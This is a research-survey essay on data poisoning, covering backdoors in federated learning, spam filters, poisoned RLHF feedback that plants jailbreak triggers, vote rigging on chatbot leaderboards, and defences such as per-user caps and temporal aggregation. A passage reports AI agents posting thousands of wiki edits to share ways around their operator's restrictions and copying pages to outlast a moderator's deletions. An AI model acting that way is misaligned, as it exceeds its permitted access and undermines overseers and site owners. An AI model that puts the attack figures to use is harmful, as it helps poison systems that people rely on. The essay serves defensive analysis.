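Many researchers still assume that a large share of devices is hostile. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) makes 20% of devices hostile from the first round. *XFED* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that real attacks typically need about 20%, and proposes an attack in which the hijacked devices don't have to communicate with each other. It argues that this is realistic because malware has quietly infected large numbers of devices before. Removing the need for coordination makes an attack easier to run, but the attacker still has to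 infect about one device in five.

Other studies let the server choose which devices take part in each round. In one setting of *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, hostile devices attack whenever the server picks them, so some rounds have several hostile devices and others have none. *FedPoisonTTP* assumes a single hostile device that may miss rounds and sees only the shared model.

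Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 devices, picked ten at random for each round and made between 1% and 10% of the devices hostile. They also varied the devices' speed and connections, because a slow device may miss the deadline for sending its update. Calculating a sophisticated forged update takes extra time, so a hostile device that does this is more likely to miss the deadline.

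In these conditions, several attacks that had seemed reliably strong either stopped working or noticeably lowered the model's ordinary accuracy. Results also varied more between datasets and from round to round. Chen and colleagues measured success over the last tenth of training because a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed in the one before.

They regard very large forged updates as unrealistic because, in their experiments, such updates could clearly reduce ordinary accuracy. This conflicts with the 2018 result, in which a single oversized update left accuracy unchanged. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also calls replacing the model near convergence less realistic than poisoning it over several rounds, but it warns that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade.

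Chen and colleagues illustrate the timing problem with a device that has a 10% chance of selection in each round. Its chance of selection in five consecutive rounds is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. That figure is correct for one device but understates what an attacker with several can do. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 devices would have at least one selected in about 67% of rounds, and in all of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

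Their tests also favor the attacker by using small rounds. A hostile update makes up about a tenth of the average in a round of ten devices, but only a thousandth in a round of 1,000. Attacks that worked poorly in their simulation would probably do worse in a large phone network that limits the size of updates.

Durability research has moved towards attackers who take part for longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), hostile devices could take part for the first 400 rounds, after which only honest devices continued training. The new attack's success rate remained high despite a defence called FLAME, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. This is evidence that fading isn't inevitable, but the attacker had ten times as many rounds as in the shortest Neurotoxin test.

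## User reports, ratings and votes as training data

People can report spam or rate a chatbot's answers whenever they like, whereas in federated learning the server picks who contributes in each round. But the operator still decides when to train on user feedback, how much weight to give each report or rating, and whether to use it at all.

### Poisoning a spam filter by email

A spam filter learns from messages labelled as spam or as legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation trained one filter on all its incoming mail and retrained it periodically, for example weekly. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the organisation would always label the attacker's emails as spam.

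The label is correct, so the email looks harmless as training data. The damage comes from the words it contains. SpamBayes starts by scoring each word like this:

word score = (share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose a company has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.04, which marks it as a sign of legitimate mail. If 101 more spam messages arrive, all containing "invoice", the score rises to 0.67. The thousands of messages that don't mention invoices do almost nothing to prevent this, just as unrelated web text does little to dilute a rare trigger in a language model.

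An attacker who knows nothing about the company's mail can do this to most words in the language at once by sending very long messages full of common words. In the experiments, adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues concluded that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

The paper describes this as control of 1% of the training messages, which is true but understates the attack, because each of those messages contained about 90,000 words. At 204 messages, the attack had 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original dataset. The 101 messages that made up the 1% would therefore have had about three times as many, or roughly three-quarters of all the tokens in the training data.

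A narrower attack tried to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000, the filter classified 60% of targets differently. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but they are 6%.

Timing hardly mattered in either case, because the attacker could send the messages on any day before the next retraining and nobody was expected to remove them from the training set.

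The researchers also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if including it lowers accuracy too much. It caught all the long messages and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrower attack because a message aimed at one future email has little effect on the mail already available for testing.

### False reports to Gmail

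Users who click "not spam" can choose the label a message gets, which Nelson's attacker couldn't do. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, described how some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate, hoping that Gmail's filter would learn to let similar ones through. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

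The four attempts on Gmail's filter are good evidence that real attackers try to poison a deployed system through its feedback button. Bursztein doesn't report how many accounts took part, what share of all reports they sent, or whether any attempt changed the filter, so the success rate is unknown. The attempts also targeted only part of Gmail's defences, which combined several classifiers with a reputation system.

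He also describes attackers using feedback to harm other people's content. In 2017, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. If the stores only averaged the ratings, the attack involved no model training, but the same ratings would be poisoned data if a store trained a recommendation system on them.

### What Tay learned and what it repeated

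Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter and two messaging services. Microsoft launched it in March 2016, and in less than a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended its Twitter account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay is a popular example of data poisoning, although the public evidence for poisoning is weak.

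A few hours after Tay's launch, a post on 4chan urged people to flood the bot with abuse, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The best-documented part of the incident is that users could get Tay to repeat anything by telling it to "repeat after me", as CNN (2016) reported. A program can copy a sentence on request without learning from it, so the repeated tweets don't show that one user's messages changed what Tay said to other users.

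There are some signs that Tay did learn. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted Tay's website as claiming that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But the same sentence promised a more personalised experience, which might only have meant remembering each user. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* (2016) reported that the system was designed to incorporate text from its conversations, but called "learning" a somewhat inappropriate word for this. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) claimed that Tay began by repeating abuse and soon produced it without prompting.

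Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, disagreed. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), he guessed that the repeat command was a hand-written rule left over from early development. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he later claimed that Tay ran on an open-source library of such rules. He inferred this from Tay's behaviour, without access to Microsoft's code.

Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited "a vulnerability", which fits either explanation. An offensive reply to an innocent question could come from poisoning, but it could also come from Tay's original data or from a rule that combined words badly. Users clearly controlled Tay's output, but establishing whether they also poisoned it would require Microsoft's records of what Tay stored and when it updated.

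### Paid raters who mislabel answers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The rater aims to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. They simulated this attack by altering an existing set of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic.

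The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 73% to 42.5% when the trigger was present, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at about 74%, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Getting the backdoor into the language model took about ten times as much poison. In models of both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, it appeared reliably only when 5% of comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned. In the final stage, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model grades them, so the rater no longer controls the answers or the grades. An attack on a single topic worked with 3% of comparisons poisoned, but it didn't carry over well to other topics.

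Even these figures depend on the attacker having a lot of access. The same person wrote each request and judged the answers, nobody checked the judgments, and the developer reused the poisoned requests in the final stage of training. Rando and Tramèr say a 5% poisoning rate may be impractical. A rater who completed 100 comparisons a day would need about three weeks to supply 2,100, and having a second rater check a small sample would probably expose someone who kept preferring dangerous answers.

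The poisoning rate may also matter more than the count. Training twice on data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%, even though it showed the model more poisoned requests in total. This is only weak evidence against the view that a fixed number of poisoned requests is enough at any dataset size, because repeating requests isn't equivalent to adding new ones, and every experiment used a dataset of the same size.

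### Planting claims with upvotes

An ordinary chatbot user has less control than a paid rater, because the user can't write the answer that the model will learn from. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a way around this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one and downvotes the true one. The model wrote both answers, so the feedback looks like any other.

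The experiments used open models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 examples of feedback, of which 200 were poisoned. The main results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, which was tested on both two-option and open-ended questions.

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen | Appeared in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt (5% before) | No effect |
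| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so a score of 51% for the invented animal means the model went from rejecting the claim to being undecided.

The attack mostly failed on open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. False news and the invented animal had no effect on these answers even when 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The attack did work for insecure code, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and the poisoning only had to make it more frequent. This is the most worrying result, because a programmer could copy the code without noticing the flaw.

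Dilution had little effect on two-option questions. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't cancel out the poison. This agrees with the experiments on pretraining. But a popular service might collect millions of votes, and nobody has tested the attack at that scale.

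With DPO, the other training method they tried, the false claim appeared in 11% of answers to two-option questions and 5% of open answers. In the main experiment, it appeared in 51% or 65% of answers to two-option questions, so the results don't support their claim that the attack works about as well with DPO.

The attacker needs no knowledge of the model's internals and no special access, but the attack works only if the operator trains on the votes without filtering out these odd conversations. Commercial providers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 account of an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree) as evidence that user feedback reaches deployed models. That incident wasn't an attack, and it supports only the claim that the combined ratings of many users can affect a deployed model.

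### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits a score to each model so that the differences between scores predict who wins. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the predicted chance that A wins is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/*s*))

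where *s* sets the scale. These scores are a small statistical model, and the votes are its training data.

An attacker who wants to promote one model on a voting-based leaderboard first has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified the model from the text of an answer with more than 95% accuracy for most models. They then replayed about 1.7 million historical votes on their own computers and added rigged ones.

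| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker sends far more prompts than votes because the site chooses which models appear and rarely picks the target. The 3,127 votes were only about 0.2% of all votes on the site, but they would have made up about 6% of the fifth-ranked model's new total, since it had already received 47,703. According to the paper, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, though two of its own results for leading models are higher, at 1,236 and 3,125.

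Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a model's rank more efficiently by also voting on matchups between other models. This works because the site calculates all the scores together. In an idealised test with 20,000 rigged votes, the method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on matchups that included the target. They write that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but these larger gains took many thousands.

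Adding 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the gain by one place at most. The simulation already contained about 1.5 million honest votes, so the addition made the pool only about 7% bigger, and we would expect a small effect. The result therefore doesn't show that honest votes offer almost no protection.

All of these attacks took place in simulations that did not include all of Chatbot Arena's protections. In January 2025, the site had bot detection and rate limits and was adding logins. Its developers said then that they knew of no attempt to rig the rankings.

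### Per-user caps and the price of an account

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute to the training data, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. If a user's first report counted fully, the second counted half, the third a third and so on, 100 reports from that user would count about as much as five at full weight.

A cap forces an attacker who needs more influence to use Sybil accounts. Huang and colleagues express the total cost as:

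cost = (*N* / *m*, rounded up) × price per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of recognising the target

Here *N* is the number of actions the attack needs and *m* is the maximum number of actions one account can take. They put the last term at $440, which was almost the whole cost when nothing limited the attacker.

If each account cost $1, a price invented for this example, the attack that moved a model from fifth place to first would cost as many dollars as the number of accounts listed for it in the table.

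| Lifetime cap per account | Accounts needed if the cap applies to prompts | Accounts needed if it applies to votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 206 | 4 |
| 100 | 2,060 | 32 |
| 10 | 20,600 | 313 |

Capping prompts is about 66 times as effective as capping votes, because an attacker uses most prompts waiting for the right model to appear. But a lifetime cap of ten prompts would also drive away honest visitors. A chatbot company can avoid this problem by letting people vote as often as they like and training on only the first ten votes from each person.

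Caps on votes per account are much weaker against attacks that need few votes. The 200 poisoned examples in *LLM Hypnosis* would take 20 accounts at ten votes each, or $20 at $1 an account. Even with a cap of one vote, the attack would cost only $200. To raise the cost further, the operator has to make accounts more expensive, for instance by requiring a phone number. At $50 an account, the attack would cost $1,000 with a cap of ten and $10,000 with a cap of one. Bursztein warns that limits of this kind have helped create an active black market in accounts and internet addresses, so the attacker's actual cost depends on prices in that market.

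#### Rate limits and reputation

A rate limit caps how many actions an account can take per day but not in total, so an attacker can get around it by waiting. At 100 prompts a day, one account would need more than five years to send 206,000 prompts, while 100 accounts would need three weeks. The attacker can use more accounts or take more time, but either gives the operator more chances to notice the attack.

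Account reputation systems give new accounts little weight until they have a record of reliable reports or votes. An attacker must then buy established accounts or plan ahead and spend weeks behaving well, which supplies useful data. Operators can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. This caught crude attackers in the leaderboard simulations. However, Min and colleagues found that a disguised attack could cut detection to about 20% and keep more than 85% of its gain.

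#### Delayed use

If an operator retrains every Sunday night on everything received so far, an attacker can submit on Sunday evening and leave almost no time for anyone to spot the accounts. Waiting a month before using feedback, like the holding period proposed for Wikipedia, removes this advantage by giving the operator time to ban accounts and delete their contributions. But a spam filter has to keep up with new spam, so a month's delay could do more harm than the poisoning. A chatbot company that updates its model every few months loses much less by waiting.

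Delay also leaves time to test the new model. Bursztein suggests running it alongside the old one on the same traffic and requiring it to pass a fixed set of examples before launch. These checks should catch broad damage, such as a filter that rejects a third of legitimate mail. They are less likely to catch a single planted claim, since the models in *LLM Hypnosis* kept roughly the same scores on a general knowledge test after poisoning. To find such a claim, an operator would do better to compare the old and new models on subjects that came up unusually often in recent feedback, since those are the subjects a coordinated group is most likely to have targeted.

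## Poisoning campaigns seen in practice

The clearest case of real attackers trying to poison a deployed model is still that of spammers reporting their own messages to Gmail as legitimate. Researchers who looked for malicious images on expired domains found none. But a few groups have published huge amounts of text on the open web, and either they or their critics say it is meant for AI models.

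A headline announcing that such a group has "poisoned AI" could rest on any of four claims:

1. The group published the material.
2. A crawler fetched it.
3. A developer trained a model on it.
4. The training changed how the model behaves.

Checking whether a web page exists is easy, but finding out whether a company trained on it is much harder because most AI companies keep their training data private. Showing that the page changed a model is harder still, and ideally requires comparing the model with one trained without the page.

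Many chatbots also search the web while answering a question, so a false claim can appear in an answer without having been in the training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes making up a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than a day after it went online. Despite the post's title, they almost certainly found the page through live search, because a developer could hardly have collected it, trained a model on it and released that model within a day. Deleting the page would stop chatbots from finding it this way, but a model trained on it would keep whatever it had learned.

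### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian material and are unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. It started about two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and publishes in at least 46 languages, according to Daily Declaration (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in February 2025 that the sites published more than 10,000 articles a day.

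Meduza (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which appears to be the daily estimate multiplied by 365, not a separate count. The American Sunlight Project thought its estimate was probably too low, because its sample left out some of the most active sites. However, the network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own articles, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), so a developer who removed duplicates might discard many of its articles.

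Even so, the volume makes it plausible that some of the text ends up in training data. If one Common Crawl archive captured 12% of a year's articles and a filtering system like FineWeb's kept 8.7% of those, about 38,000 would remain. Both rates describe the web in general and may not fit these sites, but the true number could be much lower and still exceed a few hundred. The network owns the sites and can leave the articles up, so it doesn't need to predict when a crawler will visit.

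It is less certain whether the network is trying to influence AI models. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text so that language models will repeat it. They described this as only the network's "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

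#### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that a Moscow-based "news" network had spread. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which sounds like live search, but Meduza's headline described it as training data.

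*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a peer-reviewed Harvard journal on misinformation, found a much lower rate. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network. How often the chatbots cited the network depended heavily on the type of question.

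| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| 5 written to match very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| 3 on false claims that the media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |

The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Differences in scoring could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%, though the two audits also used different chatbots and questions. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users see these claims, since both audits deliberately used questions about them.

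*LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes the citations to data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable sources that a search turns up poor ones. This is probably right, because a link in an answer is good evidence that the chatbot found the page by searching. The paper's other argument, that successful grooming would have led to Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, is weaker. Poisoned training data should also have the most influence on obscure subjects, because few benign documents discuss them. And a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything.

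Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but Copilot provided nearly all the Pravda links. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The chatbots might have drawn the other 17 from other websites or their training data, or made them up. The researchers think invention is unlikely, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions, but they acknowledge that they didn't test the alternatives.

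A better test would be to compare models trained on data from before and after the network began, with live search turned off. So far, the evidence shows that the network published millions of articles and that search systems found some of them. A developer has quite possibly trained on a few of the articles, but neither audit shows that they changed a model.

### Poison Fountain and the protest against crawlers

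Poison Fountain, which Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* covered on 12 January 2026, is a rare case of people announcing that they want to poison AI models. The project asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data, according to a report by The Register excerpted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The organisers are said to work in the AI industry. The Register's source, who requested anonymity, worked for a major US technology company.

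In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, readers disagreed about the project's purpose. One saw it as a kind of copy protection that gives clean data to companies that pay and poisoned data to those that scrape. Another replied that the project's website simply describes AI as a threat and offers a way to push back. The website's statement of purpose does begin by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned about the dangers of AI. A third reader argued that making models worse, even temporarily, would allow more time for other action.

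The Register's report traces the idea to Anthropic's October 2025 announcement of the 250-document result, but wrongly summarises that result as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. The experiment tested a backdoor rather than general damage. Making a model worse for everyone seems to depend on the poisoning rate, so it would take far more text. To make up even 0.1% of a hypothetical dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the project would need 15 million pages of 1,000 tokens each to survive filtering.

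Timing is no obstacle for Poison Fountain. The website owners are willing participants, so the links can stay up until a crawler follows them.

Filtering is a bigger problem for the attacker, because a linked page of poison has to pass the filters without a legitimate article around it. One page from the website that traps crawlers reached the published FineWeb dataset, but there is no sign that it affected a model.

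Other protesters are mainly trying to make crawling more expensive. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that feeds nonsense to the automated scrapers that strain many websites. The program's developers hope to make scraping uneconomic by reducing the value of what the scrapers collect. A nonsense page can waste a scraper's time even if the scraper's operator later discards it, so the protest could succeed without poisoning anything. It would fail if operators could filter out the nonsense cheaply and kept crawling.

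There seems to be no public evidence that Poison Fountain or similar protests have made any model worse. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a company that noticed poisoned pages in its data would have little reason to announce it.

### Thousands of unauthorised wiki edits

The Pravda network and Poison Fountain's supporters publish on sites they control, whereas an attacker who edits somebody else's site has to deal with its moderators. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI took over DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers, and used it as a message board to share tips on their tasks and on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. This wasn't a poisoning attack, but it gives some idea of how much automated editing a small site can withstand.

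Reuters broke the story on 4 September 2026, and Nolan (2026) covered it for Fortune in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents "wrote to several internet sites", as quoted in *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (The Indian Express, 2026).

Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the incident found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined and attributed roughly 17,000 of them to agents. DSEWiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

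According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents began posting on DSEWiki on 24 May, and a moderator did not notice until 2 June, nine days later. Editors on English Wikipedia often react within minutes. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They also noticed the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and made backup copies that would be deleted last.

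The moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time, tens of hours in total, according to Business Today (2026). The deletions didn't stop the agents. Their activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down, but there was one more short burst in early July.

For a would-be poisoner, the nine days that the edits went unnoticed matter more than the number of edits, 13,000. Someone who left a few false sentences on a neglected wiki, instead of thousands of conspicuous posts, might go unnoticed for much longer. Common Crawl's June crawl ran from 2 to 18 June, so it could have captured some of the agents' pages if it visited the wiki. But the crawler seldom returns to sites that rarely change, and most quality filters would probably reject lists of links and notes between agents.

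The incident is weaker evidence about Wikipedia. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that agents it believes OpenAI operated had also made unapproved edits to its wikis. The edits didn't appear on pages that general readers see, and almost all were tests, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that some were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The edits therefore didn't test how quickly volunteers would remove thousands of false statements from articles. Getting 250 poisoned articles into a dump would take about 3,800 timed edits in a day, roughly twice the average daily rate during the busiest week on DSEWiki, and Wikipedia has many more people watching.

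### What people who build AI systems report

Companies were worried about poisoning well before these campaigns attracted attention. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, ahead of model theft with six, though the votes add up to 29 even though each organisation could pick only one attack. Twenty-two of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences lacked the right tools.

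These answers reflect concern about attacks rather than experience of them. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, suggested that the fame of the company's chatbot Tay might explain the result, and one financial firm mentioned Tay as the kind of attack it feared. The public evidence that users poisoned Tay is weak, so some of this concern may rest on a misunderstanding. Many organisations also had more immediate worries. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

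Reports of actual poisoning are rare. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems. The researchers read the descriptions and counted only two cases of poisoning. One was too vague to assess. In the other, a partner company's employees who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

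The only well-described case involved insiders with direct access to the labels, whereas the attackers in most web-poisoning research are outsiders. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and companies may miss successful attacks. But practitioners who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their data.

The later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues suggests that this reassurance is sometimes misplaced. About 72% said that third parties couldn't access their training data, and only 6.6% said that it was public. Yet 17% of those who reported no outside access got more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker could change that data before the company collected it, without access to the company's own systems. About 48% of all respondents also fine-tuned other people's models, so they could inherit poison from data they had never seen.

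The survey also compares the share of data that researchers assume an attacker can alter with the share that practitioners take from public sources.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Practitioners who get this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
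| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |

Researchers most often studied attackers who alter between 10% and 30% of the data, while the practitioners surveyed tended to use either a lot of public data or very little. The share of public data overstates how much one attacker could alter, because a company that takes 40% of its data from the web takes it from pages owned by thousands of unrelated people. The survey took place in 2023 and left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the handful of companies that train large language models on most of the public web.

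### The attacker that security agencies assume

Government guidance treats web poisoning as a more serious threat than practitioners' experience suggests. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK released *AI Data Security*. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the document to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, most of which use AI systems but don't train large models themselves.

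The guidance assumes an attacker with little money and no special skill. It describes buying expired domains and editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot as "reasonably straightforward", and advises anyone who uses web-scale data to treat both as viable threats. The evidence comes from 2023 work by Carlini's team, not from real incidents, and the guidance simplifies it in ways that overstate what an attacker can do. It treats the $60 that buys control of some images as the price of an effective attack, and the 6.5% success rate for timed edits as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison.

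The advice on known weaknesses is sound and largely repeats the defences Carlini's team proposed: hashes for lists of links, and random order or a holding period for snapshots. The guidance also states that none of these defences works for pages crawled from the open web, where there is no trusted original to compare against. It advises organisations that can't check such data themselves to avoid it for now.

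Some of the agencies' other suggestions work badly against the Pravda network. They recommend trusting crawled material that appears on many websites, because an attacker would have to poison them all. The Pravda network republishes the same claims on about 150 sites, so a developer who only counted websites could mistake its output for independent agreement. To avoid this, the developer would need to know who owns the sites, or at least recognise the copied text. The agencies also suggest that sudden changes in a model are more likely to come from an attack and slow ones from ordinary changes in its data, but a network that adds 10,000 articles every day for years would produce a slow change.

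The guidance also recommends adding benign data to outnumber the poison when only a few examples are poisoned. That could well help against false claims like those of the Pravda network, but the 250-document experiments, published five months later, suggest it would do very little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

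## Timestamps as a limit on when an attacker can act

An attacker with enough Sybil accounts can exceed any assumed limit on the number of poisoned examples, but can't post in the past. Wang and Feizi used this limit on timing to build a certified defence, meaning one with a mathematical proof that the model's answer will stay the same. The proof holds for any number of poisoned examples, provided the attacker is active only within a limited period.

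### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi measure an attack by the birth dates of its poisoned examples. If *t*_first is the earliest of these dates, *t*_last is the latest, and data collection ends at *t*_end, then:

earliness = *t*_end − *t*_first + 1

duration = *t*_last − *t*_first + 1

Suppose collection ends in December, and the attacker poisons data from May to August.

| Jan–Apr | May | Jun–Jul | Aug | Sep–Nov | Dec |
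|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Attack begins | Attack continues | Attack ends | Clean | Collection ends |

The earliness is 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 months, and the duration is 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 months. Examples that the attacker removes, for instance by blocking someone's upload, also count as poisoned.

The proof assumes that attackers can't set birth dates directly. If an attack runs from *t*₀ to *t*₁, every example the attacker adds or removes must have a birth date between *t*₀ and *t*₁, though the attacker can choose which date by choosing when to act.

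### One vote per month

The defence, called temporal aggregation, trains a separate classifier on each period's data and takes a majority vote of the latest *k* classifiers. With monthly periods and *k* = 24, the developer trains one new classifier each month and drops the oldest from the vote.

An attack with an earliness of 8 months can affect the 8 newest classifiers but not the other 16. The proof assumes the worst case, in which all 8 vote for the attacker's answer.

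| Vote of the 16 untouched classifiers | Worst-case final vote | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 3 | 13 to 11 | Yes |
| 12 to 4 | 12 to 12 | Only if the tie-breaking rule favours the original answer |
| 11 to 5 | 11 to 13 | No |

Poison inserted in a single month can change only one vote, whether it is one example or a million. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on benign data diluting the poison, which matters because a few hundred documents can be enough for a backdoor. The guarantee also holds for data that may already contain poison. If the 16 oldest classifiers vote 13 to 3 for the model's answer, no attack that began in the last 8 months can have changed that answer.

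The guarantee ends at 12 months because the attacker may then control 12 of the 24 votes, and even a unanimous vote by the other 12 would only produce a tie.

Protection against a given duration is harder to prove than protection against the same earliness. An attacker limited to 8 months of earliness can affect only the newest classifiers, but one limited to 8 months of duration could have acted at any time in the past two years. The answer therefore has to stay the same after the loss of any 8 consecutive votes, including the 8 that supported it most strongly.

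Training each classifier on several months of data makes this worse. With three months each, poison from March gets into the classifiers for January to March, February to April, and March to May. In general, an attack can affect this many classifiers:

classifiers affected = duration + months per classifier − 1

An 8-month attack affects 8 of the 24 classifiers if each uses one month of data, 10 if each uses three months, and 13 if each uses six. Thirteen is a majority, so no guarantee is possible. Using more months of data doesn't weaken the guarantee for earliness, because a classifier whose data end before the attack begins stays clean however far back its data go.

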